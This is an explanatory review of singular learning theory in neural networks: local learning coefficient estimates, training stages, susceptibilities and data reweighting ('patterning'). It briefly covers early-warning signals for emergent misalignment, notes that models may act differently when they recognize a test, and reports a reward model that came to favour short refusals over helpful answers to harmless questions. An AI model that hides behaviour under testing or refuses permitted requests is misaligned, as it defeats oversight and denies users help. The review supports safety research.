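In public checkpoints of five Pythia models, the previous-token head had formed by about 1 billion training tokens, while the ability to copy appeared at about 2 billion. This shows the order is the same in ordinary language models, but the analysis was retrospective. Howe stresses that the method works only for an ability with a known precursor. It also requires comparison runs in which the ability can't develop, which a company that trains one very large model doesn't have.

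Fine-tuning experiments on emergent misalignment could provide such comparisons more easily. Testing a proposed signal on the models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on secure code, and on those that stayed aligned after training on insecure code, would show how often it gives false alarms. One candidate signal is how closely the changes in a model's weights line up with a direction already associated with misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein call this promising but note that the evidence comes only from models with about 7 billion weights.

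Zhang and colleagues found that a model's activations on a set of test questions, measured before fine-tuning, predicted 20 to 50 percent of the variation in how well aligned its later answers to those questions were. The method could help testers choose which questions to ask during training, but it doesn't predict when misalignment will appear.

An internal signal also has to be better than testing the model's behavior directly. In a run of 40 steps, developers can test every checkpoint and return to an earlier one if the model gets worse, so a warning a few steps ahead adds little. An early warning would be more valuable when a test is expensive, when the harmful behavior appears only in situations testers haven't tried, or when the model behaves differently because it recognizes the test. None of these experiments measured false alarms under those conditions.

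## Singular learning theory and the local learning coefficient

Howe's early warning required knowing which attention head forms first, but for most abilities nobody knows the mechanism in advance. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book, suggests a more general approach, which is to measure how freely the weights near a solution can change without raising the loss. If a network reorganizes how it computes its answers, this freedom may change even when the loss curve looks smooth.

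### Why standard statistics fails

A network that computes y = a·b·x fits the target y = x with any two weights whose product is 1, so the best weights form a curve instead of a single point. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) gives a similar example for ReLU units. Multiplying a unit's input by a positive number and dividing its output by the same number changes the weights but not the function.

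Textbook statistics assumes that different weights give different functions and that the loss is bowl-shaped around the best weights, rising in every direction. Under these assumptions, the posterior approaches a normal distribution around one point as data accumulate, and every weight adds the same amount to the model's complexity. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between models, includes a penalty of ½ log n per weight, where n is the number of examples.

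The proofs require an invertible Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small changes to the weights affect the model's predictions. For y = a·b·x, moving along the curve where a·b is constant doesn't change the predictions, so the matrix has an eigenvalue of zero and no inverse. Statisticians call such models singular. The number of weights is a misleading measure of their complexity, because even a weight that does nothing adds to the count.

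### Measuring degeneracy by volume

Watanabe's theory replaces the number of weights with a measure of volume. Take a local minimum of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by at most ε. As ε shrinks toward zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), c is a constant, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity, which is 1 in all the examples below. When the LLC is low, the volume shrinks slowly, which means many nearby settings are almost as good as the best one.

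| Excess loss near the minimum | Number of weights | Settings with excess loss up to ε | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| u² | 1 | A segment of length 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| u⁴ | 1 | A segment of length 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| 0 (unused weight) | 1 | The whole neighborhood | 0 |
| u² + v² | 2 | A disk of area πε | 1 |
| (u + v)² | 2 | A strip with a width proportional to ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |

If ε shrinks by a factor of 100, the segment for u² shrinks by a factor of 10, but the one for u⁴ shrinks by a factor of only about 3. In the last row, raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged because the data constrain only their sum. The two weights together therefore count as much as one.

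An ordinary bowl with d weights has an LLC of d/2, so twice the LLC can serve as an effective number of weights. The LLC doesn't measure how steep the bowl is. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, stress this because people often describe good solutions as lying in broad, flat valleys. The segment where 100u² is below a small threshold is a tenth as long as the segment for u², but both shrink at the same rate as the threshold falls, so both losses have an LLC of 1/2. The losses u⁴ + v⁴ and u²v⁴ both have zero curvature at the origin, but their LLCs there are 1/2 and 1/4, respectively.

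### Free energy and the choice between solutions

The LLC matters in Bayesian inference because it helps determine which solution the data favor. The posterior probability of a region of weights is proportional to the integral of e^(−nL(w)) over that region, weighted by the prior, where L is the average loss on n examples. The region's free energy F is minus the logarithm of this integral, so a lower free energy means a higher probability. Watanabe showed that for large n,

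F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is now the loss at the region's best point. The first term appears because each example multiplies the probability by e raised to minus its loss. The second comes from the volume. After n examples, only settings with an excess loss below about 1/n keep much of their probability. Their volume is roughly (1/n)^λ, and minus the logarithm of that is λ log n.

Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.5 and an LLC of 3, while solution B is more accurate but more complex, with a loss of 0.4 and an LLC of 10.

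| Examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Favored solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.8 | 86.1 | A |
| 424 | 230.1 | 230.1 | Neither |
| 1,000 | 520.7 | 469.1 | B |

B's advantage in loss grows in proportion to n, while its disadvantage in complexity grows only with log n. The posterior switches sharply from A to B between 350 examples, where A is about 400 times as probable as B, and 500, where B is about 660 times as probable as A. Chen and colleagues found this kind of Bayesian phase transition when the posterior of their small network moved from a pentagon to a hexagon.

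The formula leaves out smaller terms, including a constant that depends on the prior. If that constant were 5 higher for B, the switch would come at about 483 examples instead of 424. When two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower LLC eventually becomes more probable, a principle that *Patterning* (2026) calls internal model selection.

None of this describes training directly, and Chen and colleagues never saw SGD reach the hexagon. Under some conditions, noisy SGD approximately samples from a posterior, which is a reason to expect it to tend toward similar solutions. But the free energy can at most show which solution is more probable given the data, not whether training will reach it or how long that will take.

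### Estimating the coefficient

Mathematicians have calculated exact LLCs for a few families of models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) lists restricted Boltzmann machines and deep linear networks among them. For other networks, researchers use an estimator that Lau and colleagues introduced in 2023:

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss of sampled weights − loss at the starting weights)

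The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a random walk that starts at a saved checkpoint. Each step moves the weights slightly down the gradient of the loss on a small batch, pulls them back toward the checkpoint and adds random noise. If the noise can move the weights a long way while barely raising the loss, the average loss stays low and the estimate is small.

Multiplying the average excess loss by nβ, where β controls how strongly the sampler favors low loss, gives the local learning coefficient. If t = nβ and the sampler visits each setting with a probability proportional to e^(−t × excess loss), the average excess loss for u² is 1/(2t), and multiplying by t gives 1/2. For u⁴, the average is 1/(4t), which gives 1/4. An unused weight doesn't affect the loss, so it contributes 0.

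The estimate depends on the sampler's settings. If the steps are too small, the walk doesn't explore enough for the estimate to converge. If the pull toward the checkpoint is too weak, the walk can escape to a better solution, and if the gradient term is too large, the estimate can explode. Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 walks of 200 steps at each checkpoint of a small language model, which took about 200 hours on one graphics processor. They based nβ on the batch size of 100, which gives about 22, because using the full dataset size required very small steps. *Exact Algebraic Computation* notes that the sampler isn't guaranteed to converge, and that convergence is hard to check when the true LLC is unknown.

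Lakkapragada compared estimates with known values. For linear networks that multiply two matrices, the estimates rose and leveled off as the rank of the product increased, much as the exact formula predicts, although the coefficients of the fitted curve were 13 to 14 percent too small. For polynomials, the estimates fell well short of the expected value, which is about half the degree. Lakkapragada attributes this to restricting the inputs to a range such as −0.5 to 0.5, so that different coefficients could give the same function. But two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval. More likely, some coefficients affect the output too little for the sampler to detect. Within that range, changing the coefficient of x⁵⁰ by 1 changes the output by less than 10⁻¹⁵. The estimator therefore counts the weights that matter at the scale of its random walk, whereas the LLC is defined in terms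 of ever smaller changes in the loss.

Checkpoints from the middle of training usually aren't minima, which causes another problem. In *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, Cai (2026) shows that on a slope with no curvature, the sampler drifts downhill and its average loss falls below the starting loss. The estimate then becomes negative by an amount that depends on how far the settings let the sampler move. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training by pulling the sampler strongly toward the checkpoint, but they call the lack of a theoretical explanation an open problem.

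Cai used an alternative estimator that needs no starting loss and is based on how much the loss varies during the walk. But the measured loss also varies with the choice of batch. In small networks trained to recognize handwritten digits, this batch noise accounted for 77.5 percent of the measured variance at epoch 40. Cai estimated the noise by measuring the loss several times at the same weights, then subtracted it. The corrected curve fell to a low point in mid-training and then rose in all five runs, whereas all five uncorrected curves fell between epochs 40 and 100. A researcher looking for stages in these curves could therefore reach different conclusions depending on the estimator.

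### Stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues used the LLC to divide a language model's training into five stages. The model was a transformer with about 3 million weights and two attention layers, with no MLPs. They estimated the LLC at many checkpoints, smoothed the curve and placed a boundary wherever it leveled off. They then looked for changes in the model's behavior and internal structure within each stage.

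| Stage | Training steps | What formed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | Predictions from the current token alone, using which tokens tend to follow it |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens, and use of each token's position |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Attention heads that look at the previous token |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads, with better use of earlier text |
| 5 | After 17,000 | No significant change found |

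By the end of the first stage, the model's predictions were within 0.3 nats of the best possible match to the frequencies of token pairs. In the second stage, it got better at completing words that its vocabulary splits into several tokens, such as "Linux". Deleting its information about position made almost no difference before step 900 but hurt its predictions afterward. The heads that would later form the induction circuit also began working together in this stage, before the change was visible in the model's outputs or attention patterns.

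The first four stages appeared in all five runs with different random seeds, so they are unlikely to be an accident of one run. In three of the runs, the last stage split in two. The boundaries also depend on checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing and how flat the curve must be to count as a plateau. Because the researchers looked for changes after drawing the boundaries, the match is weaker evidence than a prediction would be. Several abilities develop during training, so boundaries placed at random might also have some change between them. Hoogland and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say future work should test for a causal connection.

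The LLC fell during the third stage, although the model was gaining a mechanism. This is consistent with Watanabe's formula, in which a lower LLC at the same loss reduces the free energy. But the usual picture of the theory, in which solutions become more accurate and more complex, doesn't predict it. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interactions between attention heads may be responsible.

They saw a larger drop in the LLC in a second transformer, with about 50,000 weights, which learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its prompt. It first ignored the examples, then learned to use them over the next 39,000 steps. From step 40,000 to 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Meanwhile, many of the weights that rescale its vectors before the output fell to zero, which probably explains part of the drop. The average loss alone would not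 have revealed the worse performance on large inputs, but a test with such inputs would have.

In this second model, two simpler measures of the loss landscape, the total curvature and the steepest curvatures, did worse than the LLC, revealing only one of the four stage boundaries. But the loss curve clearly showed two of them, so the LLC was needed to find at most two. In the language model, the boundaries were much harder to see in the loss, but Hoogland and colleagues didn't report the same curvature comparison there.

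### A solution that fades

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied the experiment mentioned earlier, in which small transformers first approached a simple solution and then moved away from it. Each training sequence contained 16 input-output pairs. Each input was a list of eight numbers, and its output was a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise. The eight hidden weights, together called a task, stayed the same within a sequence and came from a fixed list of M tasks.

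A model can predict the outputs well in two ways. It can use ridge regression to estimate the hidden weights from the examples in the prompt, which also works for tasks not on the list. Or it can memorize the M tasks and average them, giving the most weight to those that fit the examples best. Memorization is more accurate on the training tasks but fails on new ones. Its advantage shrinks as M grows, because a long enough list covers nearly every possible task.

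The transformers had 2.65 million weights. M ranged from 1 to 32,768, and one further model received a new task every time. At intermediate values of M, the error on new tasks fell and then rose during training, as the models approached ridge regression and then moved toward memorization.

Carroll and colleagues explain this with the same trade-off as between A and B. Ridge regression is simpler and slightly less accurate, so it is favored at first, and memorization is favored once accuracy counts for more. Their LLC estimates for the two solutions supported this account, but it relies on an analogy between training steps and the number of examples in the free energy formula. They also cite other explanations for a similar case, in which small transformers learned to classify from examples in the prompt and later relied on memorized labels. One is that the networks learn to use the prompt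 faster than they memorize. An explanation like this doesn't depend on the LLC, and the order of events alone can't rule it out.

### Grokking as competition between solutions

In grokking, the order is reversed, and the network memorizes the training data before it learns the general solution. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is also a competition between solutions with different LLCs. Once both solutions fit the training data almost perfectly, their losses are about equal, so the free energy favors the one with the lower LLC, which in this account is the general solution.

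They state explicitly that ranking the solutions by LLC doesn't explain the delay. The dataset stays the same size while a network groks, so reaching a critical number of examples can't trigger the switch. The details of optimization determine when the network moves from one solution to the other.

To compare the solutions exactly, Cullen and colleagues derived formulas for networks with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs. For addition modulo a prime p, each hidden unit has 2p incoming and p outgoing weights. Multiplying the incoming weights by a constant and dividing the outgoing ones by its square leaves the function unchanged, so each unit has only 3p − 1 effective weights. As long as the network isn't too wide, each distinct unit adds half that number, (3p − 1)/2, to the LLC of a typical solution, or 79 for addition modulo 53. A solution that uses fewer distinct units has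 a lower LLC, even if the network contains many more units. In their experiments, LLC estimates from the training data alone tracked the start of generalization, so in principle it could be detected without test data.

Lakkapragada tried to predict the timing as well, hypothesizing that the time a network takes to grok depends exponentially on the change in free energy, by analogy with the Arrhenius law for chemical reactions. Of 500 small networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. The relationship had the expected direction but explained little of the variation in timing. In a second experiment, with 60 networks like those of Chen and colleagues, the direction of the relationship depended on the method used to detect transitions.

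The analogy may be part of the problem. In the Arrhenius law, the rate depends on the height of the barrier between two states, not on the energy difference between them, and that difference doesn't determine the barrier's height. Lakkapragada suggests measuring the barrier as a next step.

### Whether the theory explains generalization

The best-known critique is Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023). Skalse accepts Watanabe's theorems but denies that they explain why neural networks generalize well. The LLC measures how hard a function is to specify with a particular model's weights, which may have little to do with whether people would consider the function simple or plausible. Skalse constructed a 15-parameter model of polynomials for which the theory favors an intuitively less plausible function over a simpler one.

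This can happen even in a model with a single weight u that computes y = s·x. If u is the slope s, every slope has an LLC of 1/2. If the slope is instead 5 + u³, each slope still corresponds to exactly one value of u, but near a slope of 5 the loss rises as u⁶, so that slope has an LLC of only 1/6. All other slopes, including 0, still have an LLC of 1/2. The slope 5 therefore counts as the simplest under the theory, purely because of how the model turns its weight into a slope.

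The discussion under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* narrowed the disagreement. Daniel Murfet, a leading researcher applying the theory to neural networks, distinguished two questions. The first is how models with more weights than examples can generalize at all, which Murfet thinks the theory comes close to answering. The second is why neural networks in particular do so well on real data. Murfet agreed that the theory doesn't answer this, but argued that it turns the problem into the more specific question of why networks trained on such data have low LLCs. Skalse accepted that this step was relevant and nontrivial. Murfet also conceded that some popular accounts had led readers to overestimate what the theory explains.

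Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected that the LLC depends on how weights map to functions, which he said Skalse had accused the theory of ignoring. Forré also pointed out that the theory makes a prediction about generalization. In Bayesian learning, the expected error on new data, beyond what is unavoidable, approaches λ/n. With an LLC of 10 and 1,000 examples, this is 0.01. The prediction applies to Bayesian learning with large datasets, not to a network trained with SGD. Skalse and Liam Carroll, who had written an introduction to the theory, both expected a low LLC to go with simplicity in actual neural networks. The polynomial example shows that the theory alone doesn't guarantee this, so it would have to follow from something about neural networks.

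Another objection is that the theory can need a lot of data. With too little, a tiny term in the loss can change the theoretical LLC without affecting anything researchers could measure. For example, if the loss near a minimum is u⁴ + 0.001u², the LLC is exactly 1/2, because the second term dominates in the limit that defines it. But the first term is larger until the excess loss falls to about a millionth, so an estimate from far fewer than a million examples would be closer to 1/4.

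Dmitry Vaintrob makes a similar argument about whole networks in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. In the worst case, the number of examples needed before the theory becomes accurate grows exponentially with the number of weights. The theory also applies most cleanly when weights either matter or don't. Vaintrob notes that in real weight matrices, the strengths of the directions (the singular values) decline gradually, with no gap between important directions and negligible ones. In Vaintrob's analysis, treating the weak directions as zero gives the wrong free energy.

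Vaintrob's other example is modular addition, which Cullen and colleagues also studied. An analysis of grokking with mean-field theory, a method from physics for systems with many interacting parts, found that the free energy came mainly from the many ways of choosing each neuron's weights from a common distribution, not from the shape of a basin around one solution. This directly challenges explanations of grokking that compare the LLCs of basins, at least for wide networks.

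Vaintrob still thinks the measurements can be informative where Watanabe's formula fails, because the estimator measures how the average loss responds to random disturbance, a quantity physicists call heat capacity. On this view, a plateau in the estimates could still mark a stage of training, but the estimated value would not be the LLC of the theory. Murfet likewise considers it an empirical question whether the formula works at realistic dataset sizes.

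### A test on Pythia-1B

Earlier studies applied LLC estimates to large language models but had no independently identified mechanism to compare them with. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) first identified a mechanism by intervening on the model, then checked whether the geometry of the loss was consistent with it.

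The researchers chose the open model Pythia-1B and a simple task, predicting the closing bracket that matches the most recent open one. Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 components. By removing components and replacing their outputs, the researchers found a circuit of 26 components that work in five stages, from identifying each bracket to choosing the right closing one. On held-out examples, the fully trained model got 61.4 percent of closing brackets right. Removing the information about which brackets were open from the relevant components cut this to 14.8 percent, while removing random information of the same size left it at about 60 percent.

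They then measured the causal effect and Fisher trace of each component at all 154 public checkpoints. The causal effect was how much the model's predictions changed when they set the component's output to zero. The Fisher trace was the curvature of the loss, summed over all the component's weights. They calculated a rank correlation for each component to see whether the two measures changed together from one checkpoint to the next, after correcting for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step.

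The median correlation between a component's Fisher trace and its causal effect was 0.51, and the correlation was positive for 97 percent of the components. Most of this came from a trend across the whole model. A component's Fisher trace correlated almost as strongly with the median causal effect of all components (0.50), and its correlation with the effect of another component chosen at random was still 0.26. The 0.51 correlation was for changes between checkpoints. For the levels themselves, it was only 0.15 after the corrections.

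The Fisher trace depends on how steep the loss is, so it isn't an LLC. Ji and colleagues also estimated how many directions the loss constrains, which is closer to what the LLC measures. This count was more specific to each component, and in the 118 components outside the circuit, its changes had a median correlation of 0.47 with changes in causal effect. The correlation was only 0.09 for the 26 components inside the circuit, where the count would have been most useful because the researchers knew a mechanism was growing there. As these components became more important, the loss mostly got steeper in directions that it already constrained. If ten constrained directions become twice as steep, the trace doubles but the count barely changes.

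Other results were also mixed:

- The eight attention heads in the first layer can partly replace one another. The sum of their Fisher traces tracked the sum of their individual effects (0.71) but not the effect of removing all eight together (0.03).
- At the final checkpoint, a careful LLC estimate ranked the 144 components much as their causal effects did, with a correlation of 0.64. For brackets in natural text, it fell to 0.16, although that test had only 177 closing brackets.
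- That estimate ranked the components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did (0.997), so for this purpose it added almost nothing to ordinary curvature.

One curvature measure did much better. It records how the predictions respond when a component's output becomes slightly stronger or weaker, and its changes had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in causal effect. After controlling for this measure, there was almost no remaining association between the Fisher trace and causal effect. The high correlation is less impressive because causal effect was measured by setting a component's output to zero, which is a larger version of the same intervention. The result shows that small interventions can predict the effects of large ones, which is useful for monitoring but doesn't depend on singular learning theory.

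The most serious finding is that the sampler moved too far from the checkpoints. Ji and colleagues defined a region around each checkpoint in which the model's predictions stay nearly the same, then ran SGLD with the standard settings. It moved the weights by about three to seven times their typical size, and none of the 48 random walks ended inside the region for any of these settings. Nearly all the estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true LLC. With the settings of an earlier, larger set of runs, the loss on closing brackets rose from 1.4 to 10.6 nats when the sampler moved all the weights. Guessing at random from the whole vocabulary would give about 10.8, so the sampler was measuring a model that had lost nearly all its ability to predict closing brackets.

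A stronger pull toward the checkpoint doesn't solve the problem. At the standard strength of 100, the pull alone lets each weight move by about 0.1, which is about four times the size of a typical weight in these matrices (0.024). Keeping the samples inside the region takes a strength of about 700,000. At that strength the pull overwhelms the loss, and the samples reflect little more than the researcher's choice of how far to move. Ji and colleagues instead restricted their measurements to the region directly. The loss there was so close to quadratic that correcting for its exact shape changed the count of constrained directions by only about 0.03 percent.

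Estimates from a sampler that leaves the region can still be informative. Over the course of training, they rose and fell with the model's internal record of the distance to the last open bracket, with a correlation of 0.46 after the corrections. None of the measurements inside the region followed this feature. But the sampler's estimates did not track the feature's changes from one checkpoint to the next (correlation 0.02), so a developer could not use them to tell when it formed.

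These results come from one model and one artificial task, and they don't show how far the sampler moved the weights in Hoogland and colleagues' much smaller language model. Measuring how much that model's predictions change during the sampler's random walks would show whether the five stages reflect the geometry around the trained weights or the behavior of a model the sampler had already damaged.

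## How a network's structure responds to changes in its training data

The LLC describes the loss near one set of weights for a fixed dataset. Different data change the shape of the loss and so constrain different parts of the network. A susceptibility measures this effect. The term comes from physics, where it describes how strongly a material's magnetization responds to a magnetic field.

To define it, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, start with a quantity φ that depends on the weights, such as how much the loss rises when one attention head's weights move and all the others stay fixed. They average φ over weight settings near the trained network, with low-loss settings counting for more, as in the posterior. The susceptibility is the rate at which this average changes when a small fraction h of the data shifts toward some other kind, such as legal text:

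χ = (1/nβ) × d⟨φ⟩/dh, at h = 0

The angle brackets stand for the average, and nβ is the factor from the LLC estimator. The same number is also a covariance:

χ = −Cov[φ, ΔL]

ΔL is the loss on the new kind of data minus the loss on the original data. Shifting the training data toward the new kind makes settings with a high ΔL less probable. If those settings also tend to have a high φ, the average of φ falls. Researchers can therefore estimate this change without retraining the network, by running the SGLD random walk on the original data and measuring how φ and ΔL vary together.

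Suppose a network has two weights, u and v, and its loss is u² on data of type A and v² on data of type B. The training data contain equal amounts of both. Let φ be u²/2, the part of the loss that comes from u. With nβ = 100, the average of φ is 0.005. Replacing a tenth of the data with type A lowers it to 0.00455, because the data now constrain u more tightly. Replacing a tenth with type B raises it to 0.00556. The susceptibilities predict 0.0045 and 0.0055, so they are accurate for small changes. If all the data were of type A, they would predict 0, but the true average would be 0.0025.

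### Grouping the parts of a network

Researchers can arrange susceptibilities in a table, with a row for each kind of data and a column for each part of the network. Here is an invented example with four attention heads, after subtracting each head's average:

| Kind of token | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a repeated phrase | −2.0 | −1.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| At the end of a word | 1.1 | 0.9 | −1.9 | −2.1 |
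| Line break | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Heads 1 and 2 respond alike, and so do heads 3 and 4. Principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a table, would find one pattern that accounts for about three quarters of the variation here. In this pattern, heads 1 and 2 differ from heads 3 and 4 in how they respond to repeated phrases compared with word endings. One table shows which heads respond alike at a single checkpoint, so tables from several checkpoints are needed to show whether they also develop together.

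Baker and colleagues made such tables for the 3-million-weight language model that Hoogland and colleagues had divided into stages. The model has two layers of eight heads each. The tables had a row for each of 20,000 tokens from every dataset. The first component explained 95 percent of the variation in one layer and 99 percent in the other, so the heads mostly responded alike, and the differences between their functions were in the small remainder. According to *Patterning*, the second component separates the induction heads and their first-layer partners from the other heads, consistently across random seeds. Without that consistency, a component that explains about 2 percent of the variation could easily be noise.

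When a value in the adjusted table is negative, changes to the head that make the token less probable also tend to raise the overall loss. Baker and colleagues interpret a negative value as the head supporting the token and a positive value as the head suppressing it. But they found that a token's susceptibilities correlated very little with how much its loss changed when they removed a head, which they take as a sign that susceptibilities contain new information. A large susceptibility therefore isn't evidence that the model needs the head to predict the token.

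Each token in this model has 16 susceptibilities, one per head, so researchers can also draw a map that places tokens with similar values close together. *Embryology of a Language Model*, a 2025 study that *Patterning* summarizes, followed such maps through training. As the induction circuit formed, tokens in repeated phrases spread out, widening the map in one direction. Space characters formed a fin, ordered by the number of spaces before each one.

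*Patterning* tested how closely the map depends on the data. Shortening every run of spaces in the training text to a single space made the fin lose its shape. Replacing about half of the closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50 brackets produced a new fin. However, the map with the new fin was drawn from the altered text, so some of that fin may come from the text rather than from what the network learned. A map of the original network on the same altered text would separate the two.

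### Larger models

*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) reports 510 interpretable clusters of tokens in Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million weights. About half matched features from a sparse autoencoder, a widely used tool that splits a model's activations into simpler parts. The clusters stayed coherent when measured with susceptibilities from models with up to 1.4 billion weights. Larger models therefore seem to respond similarly to these clusters, but the test can't reveal structures that only the larger models have.

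There is less evidence for models with several billion weights. Timaeus, the research organization behind much of this work, reported that in 2024 it had scaled techniques from singular learning theory to models of that size, and *Patterning* mentions preliminary susceptibility measurements in models with about a billion weights. The method also works on networks trained on physical data instead of language (*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, 2026).

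*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) raises the more basic problem that a susceptibility, as an average over sampled weights, doesn't show whether a network would respond the same way each time if training continued. Testing that requires training networks on changed data, as Wang and Murfet did.

### Working backward from structure to data

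Patterning reverses the calculation. It starts with a desired change in the averages and looks for a change in the data that would produce it. If dh lists the changes in the data, dμ lists the changes in the averages, and χ is the table of susceptibilities, then, leaving out the factor nβ,

dμ = χ dh, and therefore dh = χ⁺ dμ

The pseudo-inverse χ⁺ gives the smallest change in the data, in Euclidean norm, that reaches the target or comes as close as possible. For example, suppose we want to raise one average by 1, and two kinds of data have susceptibilities of 3 and 4. Adding 1/3 of the first kind would be enough, but the smallest change is 0.12 of the first and 0.16 of the second, since 3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.16 = 1. If all the susceptibilities for a target are zero, no reweighting of these data can reach it, to a first approximation.

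### Speeding up and delaying the induction circuit

Wang and Murfet first tried to control the induction circuit in the 3-million-weight model. They scored tokens by the second component, took those most strongly associated with induction, and multiplied their contribution to the training loss by zero, one, two or four. They trained four models in each condition.

With a weight of zero, induction heads almost never formed. With a weight of two or four, they formed earlier and attended more strongly to the right token. Models with normal weights usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of four often had three. In the first model of each condition, the second component accounted for 1.0 percent of the variation with a weight of zero and 3.0 percent with normal weights.

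Suppressing the circuit also changed the models' responses to numbers, parts of words and opening brackets. In the runs that Wang and Murfet compared, the model with normal weights had the lowest loss on the original data.

This experiment shows that susceptibilities can identify the data a circuit depends on. It doesn't show that they are necessary for this, because the selected tokens were mainly second occurrences in repeated phrases, which a simple text search can find. Howe had already prevented induction heads from forming by training on text without repetition. Wang and Murfet also knew in advance which component corresponded to the circuit.

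### Choosing between two ways to check parentheses

The second experiment is closer to the safety problem of networks that perform equally well in training but compute their answers differently. Small transformers had to decide whether a sequence of up to 40 parentheses was correctly nested. The training data left out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in the wrong order. A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just comparing the two counts. The excluded sequences show which rule a network has learned, because only a network that compares counts would accept them.

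Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained networks and compared the three that did best on the excluded sequences with the three that did worst. They looked for training examples that affected the LLC of one group much more than the other's, and found two recognizable types:

- "Almost nested" sequences would be correct without two extra closing parentheses at the end. Adding more of them should raise the LLC of the nesting solution and so favor counting.
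- "Almost equal" sequences have two parentheses too many of one kind, and closing parentheses tend to run ahead of opening ones. Adding more of them should favor nesting.

The researchers wrote programs to generate more of each type and trained 100 new networks on each version of the data.

| Training data | Average accuracy on the excluded sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" sequences | 0.004 |
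| More "almost equal" sequences | 0.497 |

When the training data included more "almost nested" sequences, all 100 networks learned to count. The other change shifted the average toward nesting, but had a weaker effect. Both rules give the same answer for every added example, so the researchers changed what the networks learned without showing them any example where the rules give different answers.

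The LLC measurements support the explanation for only one of the two changes. Adding "almost nested" sequences raised the LLC of networks that check nesting and hardly affected the others, as predicted. Adding "almost equal" sequences should have raised the LLC of networks that count, but it lowered the LLC of all the networks, most of all those that check nesting. The result was still in the right direction, but for a reason the theory had not predicted. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change may have been too large for a linear approximation, which is plausible because they replaced about a third of the original examples with the new ones.

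The experiment also needed trained networks of both kinds, which the researchers told apart using the excluded sequences. A developer who had those sequences could add some to the training data with the correct labels, which would directly rule out the counting solution. Patterning would be more useful where developers can recognize both solutions but can't train on the situations that distinguish them.

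### A reward model with 9 billion weights

The first large application is to a reward model, a network that scores answers so that developers can use the scores to train a chatbot. Reward models often prefer longer and more elaborately formatted answers, even when they are worse. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, tried to reduce this bias in a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B trained on 74,508 pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

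They used RM-Bench, a test that asks a reward model to choose the better of two answers. In its easy comparisons, the better answer is also longer or more heavily formatted, while in the hard ones the worse answer is. The researchers set a target of higher loss on the easy comparisons and lower loss on the hard ones, calculated a weight for every training pair, and retrained the model. About 5 percent of the weights came out negative, and for those pairs they swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They also tried a finer target that treated five subject areas separately. The table shows average accuracy over five runs, in percent:

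| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| First target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Finer target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

The first target reduced the bias substantially but did not improve overall accuracy. Accuracy on hard comparisons rose only from below chance (50 percent) to slightly above it. Within these comparisons, accuracy rose from 29.9 to 65.9 percent for chat answers but stayed at about 29 percent for computer code. Reweighting by length alone worked far worse. Wang and colleagues cite a model of similar size that reached 86.5 percent on the hard comparisons after training on a much larger curated dataset, so better data can help much more when developers can afford it.

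RM-Bench supplied both the target and the main measure of success. RewardBench 2 has separate questions, but the researchers consulted it when choosing the target, so neither test is fully independent.

The weights did help explain a serious side effect, a loss of accuracy on questions that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. On easy comparisons of this kind, where the better answer is a helpful reply, accuracy fell from 96.3 to 52.2 percent. The researchers suspected that the problem came from training pairs that favored a long, helpful answer over a short refusal. They found 2,112 such pairs, with an average weight of 0.27 instead of about 0.97. Resetting these weights to 1 shrank the drop from 44 to 13 percentage points without weakening the reduction in bias.

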